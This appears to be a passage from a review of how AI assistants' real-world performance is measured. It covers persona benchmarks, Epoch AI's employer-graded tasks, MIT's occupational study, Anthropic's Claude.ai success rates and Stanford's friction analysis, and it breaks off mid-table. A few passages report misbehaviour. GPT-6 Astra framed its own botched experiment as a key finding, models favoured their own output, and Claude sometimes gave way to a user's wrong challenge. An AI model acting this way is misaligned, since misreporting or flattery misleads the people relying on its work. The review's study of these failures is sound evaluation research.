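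The gap between task scores and needs scores was widest in customer service. Assistants had their highest average task score, 78.7, with users who doubted their own memory, but their lowest score for meeting users' needs, 37.1. These users wanted the assistant to check a fact against the account record, but it could complete the request without checking. In a travel task, Gemini 3.7 recorded a rental car after the user had asked to keep it provisional. It got full marks for the task and none for the user's needs. Kimi K3 asked for confirmation first and got full marks for both.

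An assistant can also do everything a patient asks and still miss a condition such as diabetes. In health conversations, GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 for meeting users' expressed needs but only 41.0 for covering the questions that a medical consultation should include.

OpenAI's models took the first four places for meeting needs, but the judge was usually GPT-6 Luna, the OpenAI model that came fourth. Language models tend to rate text like their own more highly, so the ranking may be biased towards OpenAI. That bias couldn't easily explain why the same model does much better with one persona than with another. GPT-6 Astra, for example, completed 94.7% of customer-service tasks for self-doubting users and 72.0% of the same tasks for users who asked for reasons.

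Differences between personas were otherwise fairly small. Averaged over all 20 models, the gap in task scores between the best-served and worst-served users ranged from 1.6 points in maths to 9.0 in customer service. One likely reason is that Deng and colleagues gave the assistant a description of the task, whereas the agents in PersonaCUABench had to work it out from what the user wrote. If so, most of the 36% loss came from missing or altered instructions and relatively little from the user's manner.

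### How closely simulated users resemble people

These benchmarks reproduce part of what the Oxford trial found. In PersonaChatBench's health conversations, well-informed and talkative patients gave the assistant more of their medical history than private, hurried ones did. All 20 models also covered more of the necessary questions with the well-informed, talkative patients.

But each simulated user behaves as its designers expected. Deng and colleagues found that about 96% of their simulated users passed an audit in five of the six domains, meaning they stuck to their assigned character and facts. A simulated user could pass without acting as a real person with the same background would. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues that replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 people. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave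 more complete information at the start. An agent tested only with simulated customers would have an easier job than one serving the public.

PersonaCUABench's average of 0.441 gives its four groups equal weight, but nobody knows how common each persona is among real users. If real people in those groups behaved like the simulated ones, an assistant used mostly by experts would average above 0.441, and one used mostly by older adults would average below it.

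Ratings are another difficulty. In PersonaCUABench, the language model that plays the user also supplies the satisfaction score, and Li and colleagues accept that this can't replace feedback from people. But feedback from people can't simply replace checking the work. In the appointment study, Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the clinicians' ratings and the participants' own. A patient may value a conversation that leaves them calmer and better prepared, even if a clinician notices a question the assistant should have asked.

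Neither benchmark tests the second handover the way the Oxford trial did. After closing the chat, the trial's participants wrote down what they thought was wrong and where they would go for help, and some who had seen the right diagnosis wrote down something else. A simulated user could be instructed to overlook advice, but its designers would first need to study real people to find out how often they do so.

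## Work graded to an employer's standard: Epoch AI's test of real tasks

Unlike a simulated user, an employer has to rely on the work it rates, and may reject a report that is mostly right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met that standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

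A much larger study of workplace tasks found that older models gave answers usable without edits 60% of the time. The two studies used very different tasks and pass marks.

### Tasks from one office

Epoch ran an earlier round of the test in October 2026. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

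The graders used a rubric, a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of those requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Only a score of 100% would justify handing the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in October with 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised everything they submitted.

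The models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. In one task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow but produced a chart too crowded to communicate much. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

In the November test of newer models, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor. No model met the standard for employees, which must be higher, so the same analysis could pass or fail depending on which standard Epoch used.

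The 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is surprising because the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Models with different strengths can get similar combined scores. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Different strengths can't be the whole explanation, since those two models tied on Epoch's own tasks in October. Chance may also have contributed, because two complete failures in a set of 11 tasks would lower a model's average by 18 points.

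### Eight requirements out of ten

Suppose an employer asks for a short report on how fast data centres' electricity use is growing. It has ten requirements:

1. Answer the question in the first paragraph.
2. Use the latest data.
3. Cite every source.
4. Use consistent units.
5. Calculate the growth rate correctly.
6. Include a readable chart.
7. Compare the result with earlier estimates.
8. Explain the main uncertainty.
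9. Fit on two pages.
10. Draw a conclusion that follows from the figures.

An assistant that meets eight of these ten requirements scores 80% with partial credit. With all-or-nothing grading it scores zero, because the employer can't publish the report as it is. If it misses two requirements in each of eleven such reports, it still averages 80% with partial credit, even though none of the reports is acceptable.

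The more requirements a task has, the more likely a model is to miss at least one, just as more steps in a flight change make an error more likely. A model with an independent 82% chance of meeting each of the ten requirements would meet them all about 14% of the time, and one with a 65% chance would do so 1.3% of the time.

The missed requirements are probably the hard ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out. If every task has nine easy requirements and one that no model can meet, a model can average 90% without ever producing acceptable work, and getting better at the easy requirements won't change that.

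Partial credit reflects value to the user when the missing parts are obvious and easy to add. Suppose the report takes an employee five hours to write from scratch, and the assistant's version scores 80% in either of two cases. If the assistant left out the chart and the comparison with earlier estimates, the employee might add them in an hour and save four. If it used old data and got the growth rate wrong, the employee might spend three hours finding the errors and two more correcting everything that depends on them, and save no time.

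In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Epoch researcher Anson Ho describes a similar experience in an informal forerunner of the test. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article from survey data. The first draft had no graphs and left out some survey questions. Ho gave about forty comments over two rounds, and Claude fixed some problems but introduced others. The article was readable, but it had so many small errors that he preferred to rewrite it from scratch.

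Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This makes a score of zero harder to interpret, because if Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will show a higher failure rate than Epoch's work as a whole.

### Failures that automatic grading misses

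Ho argues that benchmarks favour clean, closed-ended tasks because researchers need to run them quickly and often. His example is GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it by February 2026, when the economic effects of AI were still small.

When Epoch graded the work by hand in November, it found weaknesses that such tests rarely measure. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas. A program can check that a proposal includes a hypothesis, a method and a budget, but a grader has to know the field to recognise that someone has already tried the idea.

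The models also relied on their first attempts. This is harmless when a task has one right answer, such as the correct refund in an airline's database, and the agent has found it. But an employee usually revises the first workable version of a chart or research plan, and a test that checks only for a working result gives no credit for the improvement.

Another weakness was picking out the key findings. A typical benchmark question doesn't test this because it specifies the result to look for, such as the growth rate in 2025. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked whether the experiment had run and the percentages added up would have passed this work. Researchers could build an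 automatic test around a planted mistake like this one, but only if they thought of the mistake beforehand.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so a test that uses a model as the judge, like PersonaChatBench, might miss the difference in quality.

### Thousands of tasks and a lower bar

The larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), comes from the research group MIT FutureTech. The researchers started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. They then used GPT-5 to turn each task into scenarios of about 150 words that included all the information needed for an answer.

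The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The results cover 12,078 scenarios based on 6,648 tasks. The researchers used the survey platform Prolific to recruit graders in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each grader read five models' answers to a scenario, without being told that AI had written them, and rated on a scale from 1 to 9 how a manager would view each one.

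The failure rate depends heavily on which rating counts as a pass.

| Lowest passing score | Meaning | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Useful, at least after edits | 90% or more | 10% or less |
| 7 | Minimally sufficient without edits | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27.0% | 73.0% |

All four rows describe the same 60,845 ratings. Someone who plans to edit a draft would care most about the first row, while a company that sends answers to customers without checking them needs at least the second. The median rating was 7, which only just passes the researchers' main threshold. If graders were one point too generous, the true failure rate at that threshold would be about 50% instead of 40%.

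A stricter pass mark alone probably doesn't explain Epoch's result. Even at the highest mark, 27% of answers passed, and a model with a 27% chance of success on each of Epoch's 11 tasks from October would fail all of them only about 3% of the time. The type of occupation doesn't explain much either. Success at the main threshold ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the written parts of installation and repair work. It was about 55% in the two groups closest to Epoch's work (computing and mathematics, and the sciences).

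The larger difference is probably what the models had to do. In the MIT study, a model received everything it needed and wrote one reply, while in Epoch's test it had to find information, use software and deliver a finished product. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios exclude work that depends on opening files or repeated exchanges with other people.

### From a few hours to a week

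The MIT study attracted attention for its estimates of how fast AI is improving. In the preliminary version, from March 2026, Mertens and colleagues estimated that leading models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person three to four hours in the second quarter of 2024, and on week-long tasks by the third quarter of 2025. In the July version, which has more than three times as many ratings, they instead emphasise that success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to just over 70% over the same period.

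Moving from a few hours to a week sounds like a much bigger improvement than ten percentage points. The two can describe the same progress because success in this study depends only weakly on task length. The researchers fitted this curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log₁₀ T

Here p is the chance of success, T is how long the task takes a person, and α sets the overall level of success. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The slope β is −0.27, so the log-odds fall by 0.27 when a task takes ten times as long. If a model succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks, it should succeed on about 53% of ten-hour tasks.

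On a curve this flat, a small improvement in success rate offsets a huge increase in task length. Going from 60% to 70% raises the log-odds by 0.44. Dividing by 0.27 gives 1.64, and 10^1.64 is about 43. A model that reaches 70% on 90-minute tasks should therefore reach 60% on tasks about 43 times as long, or about 65 hours.

Mertens and colleagues estimate that the task length models can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, but that the failure rate on tasks of a given length takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. They prefer to measure progress by success rates because, when success rates barely fall as tasks get longer, even a trivial improvement would produce an enormous increase in task length.

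The required success rate matters just as much. At 80%, leading models could never handle tasks longer than about five minutes during the period. So in late 2025 they could handle week-long tasks at a 50% success rate, by the March estimate, but only tasks of a few minutes at 80%.

Task length matters far more in software. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, found a slope of −1.08 on research and software-engineering tasks. At that slope, a tenfold increase in length would cut a 60% success rate to about 34%. Mertens and colleagues tested whether METR's very short tasks caused the difference, but the slope was still −0.99 without them. They think the likelier explanation is that METR's tasks, such as finding a particular bug, are more deterministic.

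Their scenarios may also have made long tasks too easy. Much of a week's work can consist of collecting information and consulting colleagues, and the scenarios already included the results of that work. The workers who estimated each task's length may still have counted the time it takes. If so, the curve would show success falling less steeply with task length than it does in real conversations, where users have to supply the context themselves.

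### How far each result carries

Eleven tasks are too few to show that models never produce acceptable work at Epoch. A model with a 20% chance of success on each task would fail all eleven about one time in twelve. The work was also graded to only one employer's standard, and another employer might have accepted the crowded chart.

Epoch's conditions were also harsher than those most employees face. Ho writes that he usually gets many comments on his own drafts, but the models had one attempt and no feedback. The test better shows whether Epoch could hand over a task completely than whether a model could help an employee do it.

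Evidence from other clients makes it less likely that Epoch is unusually strict. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the AI passes only if its work is at least as good. The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared. Claude Fable 5 later passed 15.8%, about twice as many as Claude Opus 4.8.

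The MIT study covers far more kinds of work, but its graders never had to use the answers. A grader may give a plausible memo a 7 without checking its figures, and would find any error only after acting on it. The researchers did screen their graders, and they discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible time estimates and similar problems.

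The 40% failure rate is also an average across 41 models, from small open ones to GPT-5, all now more than a year old. Current models would probably fail less often on the same scenarios. But the researchers selected tasks where AI was likely to help, so the failure rate across all office work could be higher.

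## Success and friction in Claude.ai conversations

Epoch AI and MIT FutureTech chose the tasks they tested. Measuring how well an assistant does on the tasks people bring to it requires real conversations, which usually only the company that runs the assistant can analyse. Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed a million conversations on its chatbot website, Claude.ai. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 67% succeeded. A Stanford University study of later conversations found *friction*, any event that slows the user's progress, in 49.7%.

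Both figures come from a *model judge*, a language model that reads a conversation and labels it. Nobody asked the users whether they got what they wanted.

### How Anthropic measured success

Anthropic randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations from free and paid consumer accounts between 13 and 20 November 2025. It also sampled a million records from its API, the service that lets businesses and developers build Claude into their own software. Anthropic then had Claude answer the same questions about each conversation or record, including whether Claude had completed the task successfully.

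Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the conversations. Most of them had also used Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's summary of the results, so the model was largely judging its own work. A bias towards its own output, like the one Epoch found, would make the success rate too high.

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's staff don't read the conversations. They see only totals, and the system hides small groups. It shows a figure for a country only if the sample contains at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts there. For groups of similar requests, the minimum is 500 conversations from 250 accounts. As a result, nobody can open a conversation that the judge labelled a success and check whether the label is right.

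Anthropic could check the judge only on conversations it had permission to read, so it compared the judge's labels with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations in which users had sent feedback. For the API, it used internal and artificial examples. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that neither set fully represents real use. It also found that the judge's labels matched the human labels better when the judge answered a simple question about success rather than a detailed one.

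Anthropic describes its measures as directionally accurate and warns against treating any of them as exact. A directionally accurate judge can show that Claude does better on one kind of task than another, even if both rates are wrong. The check against user feedback may also have been too easy, because people who send feedback have often just seen something go clearly right or wrong, while many other conversations stop without a clear outcome.

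### Success rates by task and length

The table shows Anthropic's main results. Claude also estimated how long each task would take a person working alone.

| | Number in sample | Success rate | Average time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations | 999,875 | 67% | 3.1 hours |
| Software development | 147,984 | 61% | 3.3 hours |
| Personal life management | 26,460 | 78% | 1.8 hours |
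| API records | about 1 million | 49% | 1.7 hours |

Sampling error is very small: the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.1 percentage points for the 67% figure and ±0.5 points for the 78% figure. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the judge and from what it counts as success.

Success was only slightly lower for more sophisticated requests, at 66% for college-level ones compared with 70% for those that take less than a high-school education to understand. Task length mattered more, at least on the API, where success fell from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. Anthropic's linear fit to these results reaches 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly with task length, and the fitted line would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

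The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation, and small errors would change it a lot. A straight line from 67% at three hours to 50% at 19 hours falls by about one percentage point per hour. If the judge's success rates were five points too high at every task length, the corrected line would reach 50% at about 14 hours.

The 3.5-hour figure comes from a line that describes how success varies between types of task, so it doesn't mean that a typical 3.5-hour API job has an even chance of success. The API's overall success rate is below 50%, although its average task would take a person only 1.7 hours. A line fitted to individual records would pass through those two averages, so it would reach 50% before 1.7 hours. Anthropic instead fitted its line to averages for each type of task in the O*NET database, which apparently gives rare types of task more weight than they have in real traffic.

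Anthropic compares these figures with METR's, in which the success rate falls to 50% at a task length of 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for the newer Opus 4.5. METR gave both models the same software tasks and let them work alone, while Claude.ai users choose their own tasks and can step in when something goes wrong.

### Single exchanges and whole conversations

Claude's success rate was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% on the API. A Claude.ai conversation can contain many messages, but an API record is a single request and its reply. Nothing links an API request to earlier ones, so Anthropic can't reassemble the full exchange. The gap therefore doesn't show that Claude works less well for businesses.

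Suppose a programmer asks for help with a script that crashes. Claude's first fix fails, the programmer pastes in the new error message, and the second fix works. This counts as one successful conversation on Claude.ai, but as one failed record and one successful record on the API, which is a 50% success rate.

Splitting a task into several records can also hide a failure. If an agent makes ten API requests to repair a program and only the last one fails, 90% of the records are successes but the program is still broken. Some records come from the middle of a session, where the judge may not be able to tell what the full task was. The 49% is therefore closer to a success rate per turn than per task.

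Anthropic suggests that Claude.ai does better because users can clarify their requests and correct mistakes. If that were the only difference, users would have to turn about 35% of initial failures (18 of every 51) into successes to raise the success rate from 49% to 67%. That is plausible, but the data can't confirm it.

Differences in subject matter don't seem to explain much of the gap. Computing and mathematical tasks make up 52% of API use and 36% of Claude.ai use. On Claude.ai, software conversations succeeded 61% of the time and the rest about 68%, so raising the coding share by 16 points would lower the overall success rate by only about one point. API tasks are also shorter on average, which should make them easier. But tasks in the same category can differ a lot, since a business might send Claude thousands of awkward documents that people would be unlikely to paste into a chat.

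### How users' choice of tasks affects the rate

People tend to bring Claude tasks they think it can do, so its success rate on those tasks is probably higher than it would be on all their work. Their choices also change as models improve, which makes success rates hard to compare over time.

In an invented example, a group of users has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. An older model succeeds on 80% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. The users know this, so they bring it all the easy tasks but only 10 of the hard ones. The model succeeds on 51 of the 70 tasks it receives, or 73%. If they had brought all 100 tasks, it would have succeeded on 60%.

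A better model then succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 45% of the hard ones. The users now trust it with all 100 tasks, and it succeeds on 72. The observed success rate has fallen by a point, although the new model is much better at both kinds of task and completes 21 more tasks overall.

Anthropic also warns that its own figures might not improve with a more capable model, because people would bring it harder problems. Harder problems may also explain why, in its comparison of countries, success rates were lower where users wrote more sophisticated requests. Anthropic suggests that more educated users may attempt harder tasks.

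Users also choose their model. Anthropic (2026) found that in February 2026, paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, then the company's most capable class of model, for 55% of computing tasks but only 45% of educational ones. Opus could therefore have a lower success rate than a weaker model simply because it gets more of the difficult work. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

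### Experienced users and later figures

The February data, which Anthropic published in March, also showed that experienced users succeed more often. Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, again using a million Claude.ai conversations. Claude judged 73.1% of the experienced users' conversations successful and 66.7% of the newer users', according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). The gap is 6.4 percentage points, which Anthropic describes in relative terms as a 10% higher success rate.

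Experienced users might simply bring easier tasks. To test this, Anthropic used a regression, a statistical method for comparing groups while holding other differences constant. Before these adjustments, the gap was about 5 points. It fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared only people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a particular company. When Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country and whether the task was for work, study or personal use, the gap was about 4 points.

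People may learn to get better results from Claude as they use it. Newer users handed over a task with little discussion in 38.1% of conversations, compared with 29.4% for experienced users, who more often worked through several versions.

But the gap could appear even if nobody learned anything. Suppose half of new users succeed 73% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 66.5%. If everyone in the less successful half gives up within six months, the remaining users succeed 73% of the time without having improved. Anthropic has no data on people who left, so its controls can't rule this out. Early users may also have been more technically skilled from the start. Following the same people from their first week would be a better test.

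The overall success rate in February must have been between the two groups' rates of 66.7% and 73.1%, so it was probably a little higher than November's 67%. This is weak evidence that Claude improved, because the mix of conversations also changed. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because new users were asking simple questions about things like sports results.

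The main text of Anthropic's next report, which covers spring 2026, gives no overall success rate. Anthropic did add a new label for what each conversation produced, and found that 93% of conversations produced some output, most often an explanation, a document or guidance. This figure doesn't measure success, because a report with a wrong growth rate still counts as a document.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

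A model judge can label a real success as a failure, or a real failure as a success. These mistakes don't usually cancel out, so the observed success rate can be far from the true one even in a sample of a million conversations.

Suppose a judge passes 95% of true successes and 30% of true failures. Both figures are invented, because Anthropic's description of its judge as directionally accurate doesn't include them. If 569 of 1,000 conversations succeeded and 431 failed, the judge would pass about 541 of the successes and 129 of the failures, or 670 in total. The observed success rate would be 67%, but the true rate would be about 57%.

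To work backwards from the observed rate, let p be the true success rate, s the share of true successes that the judge passes, and f the share of true failures that it passes. The observed rate q is then:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With q = 0.67, s = 0.95 and f = 0.30, this is 0.37 / 0.65, or about 57%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

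An observed rate of 67% is compatible with very different true rates, as the table shows.

| True successes passed | True failures passed | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 67% |
| 95% | 30% | 57% |
| 95% | 50% | 38% |
| 80% | 10% | 81% |
| 80% | 30% | 74% |

The assistant looks worse than it is if the judge rejects many good answers, and better than it is if the judge is too lenient. Leniency seems the more likely problem when the judge has only the text, because it can't detect a confident wrong answer if it makes the same mistake.

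The correction works only if the judge does better than chance, meaning that s is greater than f. It also requires good estimates of both, which come from conversations whose real outcome is known. If researchers had 50 known failures and the judge passed 15 of them, the estimate of f would be 30%, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 43%. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 46% to 64%. Having a million conversations hardly narrows this range, because the uncertainty comes from the small sample of known failures.

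Those 50 failures also have to resemble the failures in the full sample. If they come from users who sent feedback, they may include unusually obvious ones, and the judge would then miss failures more often in ordinary conversations than it did in the check. Comparing the judge's labels with a researcher's also only measures how well the two agree about the same text.

The judge's errors can create or hide differences between tasks. If the same invented error rates applied to both, the true success rates would be about 74% for personal life management and 48% for software, a gap of 26 points instead of the observed 17. But software failures may be easier for the judge to spot, because programmers paste in error messages. If it marked 10% of software failures and 50% of personal failures as successes, the true rates would be 60% for software and 62% for personal tasks.

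The same errors carry over into anything calculated from the success rates. For example, Anthropic used the rates to cut its estimate of how much AI could add to annual labour productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to about 1.0. The revised estimate is still too high if the judge is too lenient.

### The Stanford friction study

A success label describes the result of a conversation but not how difficult it was to reach. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied the difficulties in 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. Their Stanford team was one of three outside groups that Anthropic allowed to study its usage data.

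The Stanford team wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them through its analysis tool. The team received only totals and descriptions of groups of similar conversations. Anthropic paid for the analysis and could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but according to Anthropic (2026), the researchers were free to publish findings it didn't like.

Claude first answered a yes-or-no question about whether each conversation contained any friction, breakdown, difficulty or misalignment. Its examples were misunderstandings, incorrect outputs, unmet expectations, clarification loops and failed attempts. The answer was yes for 124,224 conversations, or 49.7%.

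This definition covers very different events, from a dangerously wrong answer about a medicine to a user having to explain twice that a poem should rhyme. Useful questions may also count as friction, since a few questions of the kind that GPT-4o failed to ask in the Oxford medical trial could look like a clarification loop. An assistant that asks more questions instead of guessing could therefore fail less often but show more friction.

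The researchers divided the friction by its source.

| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 19.4% | 9.6% |
| The model | 38.6% | 19.2% |
| Both, with one problem compounding another | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Nearly all friction from users came from underspecified requests (18.8%), though a few users deliberately tried to cause trouble (0.6%). Friction from the model came mostly from things Claude couldn't do (28.5%) and information it invented (8.3%). In the compounding cases, the user left something out and Claude misread what they wanted.

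Incomplete requests therefore played a part in about 61% of conversations with friction, or 30% of all conversations. The Lost in Conversation experiment showed that models do much worse when they get instructions in pieces, but it couldn't measure how often real users leave things out. The Stanford figure suggests that they often do. That figure excludes incomplete requests where Claude guessed correctly, and some of the missing details may have been trivial, so it can't simply be combined with the experiment's failure rates.

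Friction was often high in difficult or creative work, such as debugging software and developing a brand. Longer conversations may be part of the reason. High-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for tasks with no lasting consequences. If every turn in both groups had the same independent 8% chance of causing friction, 42% of the shorter conversations and 64% of the longer ones would contain some.

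### Which recovery moves worked best

Users actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. The most common approach, at 49.7%, was to clear up the misunderstanding directly, for example by correcting Claude or supplying a missing file. (The overall rate of friction is also 49.7%, by coincidence.) Another 22.3% reworded or repeated the request, and 0.8% started again within the same chat. Passive responses included changing the subject and telling Claude to fix the problem without explaining what was wrong.

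The judge also labelled the friction productive, unproductive or mixed. Productive friction leads to clarification, better understanding or an improved result. The table shows how often friction was productive after different moves.

| What the user did | Productive |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
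| Asked questions to clear up a possible misunderstanding (all kinds) | 67.1% |
| Repaired a misunderstanding (all kinds) | 61.8% |

Rewording a request without changing its substance was less effective, with 19.8% of such cases unproductive. When users removed an image and tried again, 40.4% of cases were unproductive.

This fits the results of the laboratory experiments. An assistant that has misunderstood a request needs new information, and different wording doesn't necessarily provide any. For example, telling Claude "the meeting is in Lisbon, not Madrid" gives it information that a more polite request for the same itinerary would not.

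However, the figures don't prove that challenging Claude works better than rewording. Users who can challenge its reasoning have already found the weak point and may know enough to finish the task alone, while users who reword a request may not know what went wrong. People who removed an image had often run into something Claude couldn't process however the request was worded. Only an experiment that assigned recovery moves at random could separate the effect of the move from the user's knowledge and the type of problem.

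The labels' definitions also favour some moves. Friction counts as productive if it leads to clarification, so a user who asks a clarifying question and gets an answer has nearly met the standard, whether or not the task succeeds. If a user wrongly disputes a correct calculation and Claude gives way, the exchange can also look productive when it isn't, because the text shows a problem raised and apparently resolved.

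The most important gap in the results is that the Stanford data can't show how well it works to start a new conversation, as Laban and colleagues recommend. The 0.8% covers only people who restarted within the same chat. Someone who opened a new chat would appear as two unrelated conversations, perhaps one with unresolved friction and one that went smoothly, which would be a single success if counted by task.

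### How reliable the friction labels are

The researchers couldn't read the Claude.ai conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each measure, they labelled ten random conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. At first the labels matched 56% of the time. They then used the disagreements to rewrite the questions until all the labels matched.

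The 100% agreement doesn't measure accuracy on new conversations, because the researchers kept changing the questions until they worked on those ten. A fresh set would be a better test, but ten would still be too few, because a judge that agreed with people only 74% of the time would match all ten labels about one time in twenty.

The next check used 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the labels were spread across categories. The score is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. The labels for whether friction was productive scored 0.75. This shows that the judge used different categories, but not that it used them correctly, since a judge that picked labels at random would score close to 1.

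WildChat also has more casual and creative conversations than Claude.ai. Anthropic found that some of the outside researchers' questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld an entire measure from a group at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had distorted the results.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns the researchers that Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one, even if it is minor. The Stanford team reduced this risk by first asking whether there was any friction. But a broad question with a list of possible problems could still lead Claude to flag minor ones.

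The correction formula shows how much the judge's errors could affect the estimate. If the judge flagged 90% of conversations with real friction and 20% of those without, the true friction rate would be about 42%. If it flagged 80% and 5%, the true rate would be about 60%. The researchers expect only a small number of wrong labels, but ten conversations per measure are too few to establish that.

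The breakdown by source is less certain than the overall rate. Claude described each source in a sentence, software grouped similar sentences, and each conversation went into one group. Anthropic advises against treating the sizes of such groups as precise, because rerunning the process would produce different groups. The difference between 38.6% for the model and 42.0% for compounding problems is too small to rely on. Even a clear difference would depend on how Claude assigns blame between itself and the user.

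The data also don't cover what happened after the last message. A user may leave because the answer was perfect, because it was useless, or for an unrelated reason. If a user accepts a wrong answer without noticing the error, the conversation contains no complaint for the judge to detect. The study excludes Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's products for longer tasks that Claude carries out as an agent, so it provides little evidence about failures in that kind of work.

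### Why 49.7% friction and 33% non-success are different

If 67% of conversations succeed, 33% don't. Because some conversations fail without any friction, subtracting that 33% from the friction rate, which gives about 17%, doesn't measure how many ran into trouble and recovered. An invented set of 100 conversations, with the friction rate rounded to 50%, shows why.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
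|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 28 | 22 | 50 |
| No friction | 39 | 11 | 50 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

In this case, 28 conversations succeeded despite friction, instead of 17, and 11 failed without friction. The two published rates are consistent with any number of failures with friction from 0 to 33.

The rates also come from different conversations, almost six months apart. Anthropic asked about the result, while the Stanford team asked whether anything had gone wrong along the way. To find out how often users recover, researchers would need both labels for the same conversations, and preferably evidence of what happened afterwards.

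## Failures users do not signal: the WildChat study

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, define an *invisible failure* as one where the user gives no overt sign that anything went wrong. For example, if a traveller asks whether a fare is refundable, gets a confident wrong answer and closes the chat, the record contains only a question and a fluent reply. They had language models label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations, and 79% of the conversations with a failure had an invisible one. Among failed conversations with more than one turn, the share was 50%.

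### The conversations and their users

The conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and come from WildChat, the public collection that the Stanford team used to test its friction labels. WildChat's creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their conversations with identifying details removed. The users are anonymous, so nobody knows how closely they resemble ChatGPT's ordinary customers. People who know that strangers will read their conversations may avoid mentioning medical or work problems.

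WildChat has one big advantage over Anthropic's data, which is that anyone can open a conversation and check whether a label is right.

Potts and Sudhof published the study in March 2026 and revised it in May. The revision uses a new two-stage labelling method, which *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) also describes. In the first stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each read the conversation and tag signs of quality or trouble, using rules the models developed over several rounds with guidance from the researchers. In the second stage, a model judges from the tags alone whether the conversation contains a failure and whether the user showed any sign of it.

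The second judge isn't given the conversation. This makes its decisions consistent and easy to trace, but it can't correct errors from the first stage. For example, if the tagging models miss an incorrect refund rule, the judge can't detect it.

### 62,557 conversations with a failure

The models found some failure in 62,557 conversations, or about 63%.

| Type of failure | Share of failing conversations | Approximate number |
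|---|---|---|
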